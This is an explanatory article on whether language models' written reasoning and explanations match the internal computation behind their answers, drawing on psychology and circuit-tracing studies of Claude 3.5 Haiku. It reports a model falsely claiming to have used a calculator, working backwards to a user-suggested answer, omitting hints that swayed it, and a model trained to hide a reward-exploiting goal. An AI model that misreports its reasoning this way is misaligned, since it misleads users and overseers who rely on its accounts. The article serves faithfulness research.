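# Whether a language model's stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer

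## What a model's explanation is and what it would have to match

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text. It can also give reasons for its answers. For example, a political scientist who uses a model to label speeches as populist or not can ask why a speech got its label, and the model will write a fluent paragraph in reply. That paragraph is a rationale, meaning any reason a model states for an answer, whether before or after the answer. The rationale is more text from the same network, and it may or may not describe the computation that produced the label.

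Researchers often assume that a model's stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about models' written reasoning. By that count, 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

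### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this as a running total: at every position in the text the network keeps an internal state, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one position, which in simplified notation is

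h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part works on the state at that position alone. After the last layer the network converts the final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One such run, from the text so far to probabilities for the next token, is a forward pass. The numbers that the layers compute on the way are the model's activations.

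Software then draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A paragraph of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes. If a user asks for only the letter of a multiple-choice option, the model can produce it in one pass, in which case all the computation that led to the letter happens in the activations, without writing any intermediate text.

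Barez and colleagues stress that a network computes many things at once, while a written explanation goes through one step after another. In their example, a network asked for the square root of 144 might retrieve 12 as a memorised fact, calculate it, and match the question to similar problems from training, all in parallel, but the explanation would mention only one of these routes. They require an explanation to be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified model of the computation that keeps the factors that mattered and relates them to each other in the right way. It doesn't have to list every number in the computation, which would be useless.

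### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Take a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and a request for its perimeter. A typical chain of thought works out the hypotenuse as √(25 + 144) = 13 and then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. By the time the network computes the "30", the "13" is part of its input, and attention can read it. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, has the general formula. With x for the question, t for the reasoning and y for the answer,

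p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The reasoning appears in the term for the answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes.

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after it has produced the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model fill in an answer field and then an explanation field. If e is the explanation, the formula becomes p(y | x) · p(e | x, y), and the term for the answer doesn't contain e. The explanation therefore can't have affected the answer, though the instruction to explain might have, since it is part of x.

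A model's explanation can correctly describe what caused its answer, but nothing guarantees that it will. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that the explanation comes from further computation conditioned on the answer, which need not involve the internal states that drove the decision. The accompanying experiment added a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B). When the study's four models were asked to explain their answers, the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three models and 6.4% for the fourth.

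Those numbers are striking, but they don't establish the mechanism. The later computation may not have used the expert's verdict at all, or it may have used the verdict without stating it. Reading more transcripts would not show which happened.

Reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, but it doesn't have to. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off Qwen3-4B's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. An unchanged answer shows that the model had an answer before the last line of reasoning. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, since it might have caught an error had there been one.

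Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's eventual yes-or-no answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. For Qwen 2.5 3B on questions of social acceptability, the probe scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and written reasoning did not improve accuracy (88% without it, 87% with it). On logical deduction, the same model's probe scored 0.69, and reasoning raised accuracy from 72% to 83%. So a chain of thought can be post hoc, meaning that the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began, and how often this happens seems to depend on whether the task requires the written steps.

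### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

Suppose a model compares job applications two at a time and always picks whichever comes first. In one pair, the first applicant happens to have ten more years of experience. "She has more experience" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the choice. "Her application came first" is faithful, though most readers would take it for a malfunction. Swapping the order of the two applications shows which reason determined the choice, because the model then picks the less experienced applicant.

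The model may well have picked the better candidate, since the rule "take the first" will do so about half the time if the order is random. More than one method can lead to the same answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the reason it stated. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, in which a sound argument for an answer is independent of how the model decided. In a real case covered in the next section, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers correctly but described a different method from the one its circuits had used.

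The mismatch can also be visible in the written reasoning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 in the next step and gets the correct perimeter. Using 16 would have given 33, so the 13 came from something outside the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, as does any comparison with the reasons people think a model should have had. They also argue that explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would not show how it decides. They think the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation that someone acts on, for example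 when a judge reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

What would a faithful chain of thought need, then? Barez and colleagues set four conditions:

- Each step is causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on some other factor that the steps cover up.
- The text is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause.
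- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

The fourth, soundness, fits poorly with the other three, because a model that reasons badly and writes that reasoning down has still given a faithful account. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying that soundness is not a strict requirement. Experiments on this subject rely mostly on the first three.

Almost no explanation would meet even those three in full. Every explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep proving this by counterexample. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which may vary by model, task and kind of input. That degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied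 Explanations*, 2026). The field has no agreed metric (*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, 2024).

### The human precedent

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position. When interviewers asked directly about position, virtually all the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the rate of target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%, but students attributed their answers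 to things like the brand's fame or their mother's habits.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explaining their own responses apply a theory, mostly one they share with their culture, about what usually causes such a response, rather than consulting a memory of what happened. The best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated her on four qualities and said how much each of five details had influenced them. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such details would influence a rating. Their guesses correlated with the participants' reports at 0.77 to 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both the reports and the guesses correlated strongly with the details' actual influence (0.94 and 0.98). For the other three qualities, the reports were mostly inaccurate, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson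 concluded that an accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed.

The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for people's mistaken sense that they have direct insight into the origins of their mental states. *Stranger than Fiction* uses a related term, "confabulation", for when someone who can't know the answer to a question gives one anyway, without intending to deceive.

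Nisbett and Wilson qualified their 1977 findings more than the paper's reputation suggests. They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, two of the paper's many critics, defended some verbal reports as data. They separated what people say while solving a problem from what they say when questioned afterwards, which is close to the distinction between a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of a polarised field. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused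 a decision, but that the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself.

Newer experiments have also weakened the pessimistic reading. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, applied "choice blindness" studies to the 1977 claims. In these studies, people choose between two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected, and many justify a choice they never made. Participants in the first such study reported only 13% of the swaps. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tracked participants' eyes during a computer version and found that participants had often noticed the swap without saying so, because their pupils widened on swapped trials even when they raised no objection.

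The strongest evidence for accurate self-report comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers also estimated the attribute weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. To apply Nisbett and Wilson's test, the researchers showed each person's choices to an outside observer, who was paid to estimate the weights accurately. The choosers' reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did.

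These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were shown on the screen as reasons to choose, and they had told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody thinks of being at the right-hand end of a table as a reason to like a pair of stockings. People seem to report well on reasons they weighed and badly on influences they never thought of as reasons.

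### How far the comparison carries

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that model explanations may be a structural analogue of confabulation. The parallel is close in one respect. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of the everyday causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson described, so a model can give "the knit is finer" as a reason for choosing some stockings without using any information about how the choice was made. The outsider test also applies to models. If a second model or a person can predict the first model's behaviour as well as its own explanation does, the explanation is not evidence of privileged access, meaning information about the model's internal state that nobody could recover from its input alone.

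Nisbett and Wilson expected human reports to get worse with time, because people forget what was in front of them. In a language model, by contrast, attention reads from the internal states at all earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. As long as the question and answer remain in the text, a later explanation could in principle draw on the states that led to the answer. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether this happens, since the success of Morris's participants is evidence only about humans.

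Shoppers' and models' explanations are also subject to different pressures. A shopper may be too embarrassed to admit that an item's position influenced their choice, whereas *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* attributes the polish of model explanations to training that favours plausibility over faithfulness. Models are also far easier to examine, because researchers can rerun them on the same question with one word changed or record every activation while they answer. Neither was possible with the shoppers.

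## Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, but the raw numbers are hard to read. They use circuit tracing to describe one forward pass in terms people can follow, and to test that description on the model. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. In several of the cases studied, the model also explained its answer or wrote out its reasoning, so researchers can compare the text with the computation.

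### How circuit tracing works

A typical neuron in the feed-forward parts of a language model responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore can't tell which concepts mattered from a list of active neurons. To address this, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward parts using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, represents a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a concept people can recognise. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

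In simplified notation, the transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of the real feed-forward output y(ℓ). The W matrices hold learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ) and penalises using many features at once. "Cross-layer" refers to the sum in the second line, which lets a feature in an early layer contribute directly to the output of every later layer.

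Swapping the transcoder in for the feed-forward parts gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also built a transcoder for a small 18-layer research model, and there the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

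The replacement model doesn't match the original closely enough to study individual answers, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add error nodes, which restore whatever the transcoder missed and influence the result but have no interpretation. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run. These patterns determine how much information each position in the text receives from every earlier position. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

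Freezing the attention patterns, along with some scaling factors, also makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If a source feature s has activation a(s), and its connection to a target t has weight w(s→t) on this prompt, then its contribution is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The total input to t is the sum of such contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph shows these estimated causal links for one prompt, with an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the ones that matter least to the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

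At this point the graph is still a hypothesis, since it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and from there to "Austin", plus a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had used an intermediate step that appears nowhere in its text. (Experiments on introspection inject concepts in a similar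 way, to see whether a model can report them.)

Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the procedure holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, which makes certain effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check feature labels exhaustively. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active, so a label such as "the sum ends in 5" is based on all of them.

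For 36 + 59, the attribution graph contains two main paths that run in parallel:

- The approximate path starts from features for the rough size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path starts from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, in effect a memorised entry for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

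The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for 95 receive input from both paths. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision, but the paths combine in the same way.

Interventions on the original model mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. In the first test, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits, which are less reliable evidence than the separation between the paths.

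The lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a 9 + 9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to be part of how the model adds in general, not only in prompts written as sums.

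Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model, in conversation, to give 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch to the method it described.

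The explanation is partly right, since the model does use something like a memorised 6 + 9. But the graph has no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. The tens digit comes from the estimate of the total, which the explanation leaves out.

### Why explaining and calculating come apart

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating its training text, where people usually explain addition by describing carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights to favour whatever internal method produces the right digits. The training text contains the answer "95" but doesn't describe how a neural network should compute it in one forward pass. The model's explanation and its method can therefore develop separately, without having to match.

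This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The researchers traced how the model produced the token "95", not the words of its explanation, so they are only inferring where the explanation came from. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning.

The model's explanation fails Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, because anyone who had been to primary school could have written it. If the training account is right, explanations should be more accurate where a model's internal method happens to resemble the way people write about a problem. In those cases, imitating what people write would produce an accurate explanation even if the model had no access to its own processing.

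In this conversation the model answered in one word and then explained its answer. In a separate set of cases, Lindsey and colleagues studied reasoning written before the answer.

### Three examples of written reasoning

In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as an intermediate step. The attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to write 0.8. This matches the chain of thought, so the written step was faithful.

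Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly. The model had no calculator, but it wrote that it had used one and gave a number. The graph showed no trace of any other calculation, which suggests that the model guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They admit that the model may have done some computation that their method can't detect. For instance, it could have improved its guess by using the fact that the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

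The third problem asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 and activated a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8. The model then wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The real cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, or 0.921 if it is in degrees. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model chose the intermediate step to reach an answer it had been given.

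Two experiments tested this reading. The first suppressed each group of features in the circuit. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8, and suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made a response that began with 8 less likely. The second experiment changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, which also came with a suggested answer, the model always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result, though its chain of thought sometimes included second-guessing.

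The two tests support each other. Varying the suggestion involves only prompts and outputs, so flaws in the transcoder can't affect it, but it shows only that the suggestion determined the answer, not how. The suppression tests show how by linking the 0.8 to a division that the text never mentions.

The cosine case also shows how a chain of thought can be unfaithful even if its steps affect the answer. Once "0.8" is in the text, multiplying it by 5 does give 4, so an experiment that edited the 0.8 and checked whether the answer changed might count this reasoning as faithful. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the steps may be causally relevant, but the account is incomplete because it leaves out the suggestion that the 0.8 came from.

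Working backwards from a target is not in itself unfaithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for a chosen end word into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. This is an acceptable way to write a poem, but working backwards is misleading in the cosine problem because the text presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

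The model's reasoning was faithful for the square root but not for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on unfaithful reasoning when a question is too hard for it. This is plausible, since a model that can do the intermediate step has less need to work backwards from someone else's answer, but a comparison of two problems can't establish it.

### A rationale that matches the computation

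Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which a post-hoc explanation agreed with the model's internal features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure (162/98) and mildly elevated liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if limited to one. The model answered "visual disturbances". It then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that visual disturbances were a warning sign of its severe form.

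Features for preeclampsia were active before the model named a symptom, although the prompt never mentions the condition. Pregnancy features contributed most to this activation, followed by features for blood pressure and then for the other symptoms in the prompt. The preeclampsia features activated features for more symptoms of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, which were the model's two most likely answers. The model also represented a different diagnosis more weakly, through features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders.

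When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. This is good evidence that preeclampsia was a cause of the original answer, as the model's explanation implied. The explanation is still a simplification, because it doesn't mention the rival diagnosis and refers to the patient's "presentation" as a whole, although some symptoms counted for much more than others.

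The model's explanation could match its internal computation even if the model had no access to its own reasoning. Medical texts connect high blood pressure in pregnancy to preeclampsia, and preeclampsia to visual disturbances. A model that learned those connections could use them once to choose a symptom and again to justify it, without the justification depending on any record of how it chose. Finding out whether it does would require changing the internal cause of the answer, while leaving the prompt alone, and checking whether the explanation changes too.

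The evidence is less clear in another medical example, in which a 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its stated reason was that this was the most critical question because chest pain could indicate an acute and possibly life-threatening heart condition. The graph did contain features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the danger of the condition had influenced the choice, or whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. The stated reason may have been the real one, but the graph doesn't establish that.

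### What the graphs can miss

These examples are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents successes. They rightly describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute a step as stated, invent one, or work backwards to one. We don't know how often it does each, and the square-root and cosine problems don't show that a third of its reasoning is faithful.

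The researchers chose the cosine prompts because they already suspected that the reasoning was false. Looking for an unknown influence in an ordinary transcript would be harder, and finding no suspicious path would be only weak evidence that there was no such influence, since even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes. In one case, the user wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. A graph can also miss the role of inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and the name of a famous person suppresses them. If the model answers because those features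 were suppressed, a graph that shows only active features will omit part of the reason.

A transcoder could reproduce the model's outputs through different steps from the ones the model takes. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an analogy between capitals and countries. Transcoders that work one layer at a time show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version shows only features in the first layer. The cross-layer version is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this problem in a toy model whose circuit is known. There, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a computation with many steps as a sum of one-step computations, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged it to do so. The paper has only preliminary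 evidence that the same thing happens in real language models.

Interventions partly protect against this. Across pairs of features, the graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. In the cases above, the evidence is therefore better for which features mattered than for the exact sequence of steps. The claim that the suggested 4 influenced the 0.8 is well supported, but it is somewhat less certain that the model passed through a distinct stage of "dividing by 5".

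One experiment came closer to a test with a known answer, because it used a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to please reward models (programs that score a model's outputs during training) by exploiting their biases. Training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so its account of its motives was unreliable by design. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the chat format. One supposed bias was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. However, when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another of its trained habits, most of the influence came from paths that bypassed these features.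 A known hidden motive may therefore explain only part of a given answer.

Groups outside Anthropic have also tried the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to GPT-2 Small, an old and much smaller model, on a task that other researchers had already analysed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to supply a later year. Goodfire found features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, as expected, but some of them promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was. One would favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The earlier analysis had found neurons that did depend on the starting year. These results support the claim that circuit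 tracing finds relevant features, but they also show that two methods can divide up the same computation differently. The study isn't a replication of the addition or cosine cases, which concern a different model.

The human effort required limits the method's practical use. Anthropic estimated that tracing takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a modern model's chain of thought can run to thousands. Two later papers try to make the method more systematic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each step of written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. Both still rely on transcoders, so the doubt about whether the replacement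 works the same way as the original applies to them too.

### Why did the model use the hint?

In the cosine case, Lindsey and colleagues could show that the model used the suggested answer, but not why it attended to it, because their method for building graphs copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. Attention carries the "4" from the user's message to the place where the model writes the cosine. The researchers guessed that features for using hints, or for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), might be involved, but they could not confirm this from their graphs.

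For some prompts, the original attribution graphs leave the model's answer unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph correctly traces that answer to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't show why the model attended to B rather than A or C.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this four months later. Attention works through many units called heads, each of which scores how strongly one position should read from another. For a reading position q and an earlier position k, the score is, in simplified form,

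score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ · W_QK · x(k)

where x is the internal state at each position and W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. If each state is a sum of features, plus a constant and an error term, then multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. A large positive term means that this feature at q and that feature at k together drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so that they know which heads to examine.

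For the question about the war, the method found attention heads that tend to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. The method only partly showed how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes prevented further tracing.

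In the same paper, Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly says yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. They found that certain heads checked whether the 5 fitted with features for numbers that are 5 apart. They found no clear evidence that the model worked out the sum and compared the result with 23. The researchers didn't ask the model how it had decided, but if it had described working out the sum, that explanation would have been unfaithful in much the same way as the story about carrying the 1.

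In principle, this method could explain why the model attends to the hint. A researcher would find the heads that carry the "4" forward and list the pairs of features that raised their attention scores. The model may mark a user's worked answer with something like the "correct answer" features, but that is a guess, and Kamath and colleagues do not return to the cosine prompt. A head's attention to one position also depends on how the other positions score, and their method still requires manual inspection to find the features that reduced attention to those positions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still described the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed another way to break attention scores into interpretable parts.

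Other work covers many more examples but doesn't trace the mechanism in detail. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and trained probes to predict this from the model's activations. They kept only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full chain of thought, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

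This suggests that the cosine case is not isolated. In three other models, on thousands of ordinary questions, the activations contained information about the hint's influence that the text did not reveal. But a probe only detects a correlation and doesn't show how the hint changed the answer. It might succeed partly by detecting the model's uncertainty about a question, since a hint is presumably more likely to change an uncertain answer.

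Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and less often for Llama, though still well above chance. Their accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose again towards the end, as if the hint became relevant again when the model had to commit to an answer. The probes also recovered the hint accurately when the model had ignored it and kept its own answer, so finding the hint in a model's activations is not enough to show that it caused the answer. To show that, researchers need either a run without the hint, as in this study, or an intervention on the features themselves, as in the cosine case.

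## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can edit a chain of thought that a model has written, have the model answer from the edited version, and check whether the answer changes. This method requires only text, whereas circuit tracing requires access to the model's activations and hours of work per prompt. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Later researchers have reused and criticised these tests, and have overturned some of the results.

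Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters (learned weights). It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science (ARC Easy) to algebra word problems (AQuA). For each question, it wrote 100 chains of thought, which averaged about four sentences. They then prompted the model for the single most likely answer.

### The four tests

Each test can rule out one way in which the reasoning might be unfaithful.

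| Edit to the chain of thought | Failure it can rule out | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation: cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning | Large differences between tasks |
| Mistake: put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The same failure, since a model that had already settled would ignore the error | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
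| Paraphrase: reword the beginning and let the model continue | The wording carries hidden information that human readers miss | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Filler: replace it with rows of dots | The benefit comes from the extra forward passes, whatever the text says | No gain in accuracy from the dots |

In one question from the mistake test, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning. Continuing from there, the first model got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Here the model clearly used the edited reasoning. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some of the edited chains may have contained no error.

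The paraphrase test withheld the question from the model that reworded the reasoning, so that the model couldn't add help of its own. It reworded only the beginning of the reasoning because the last sentences usually state the answer.

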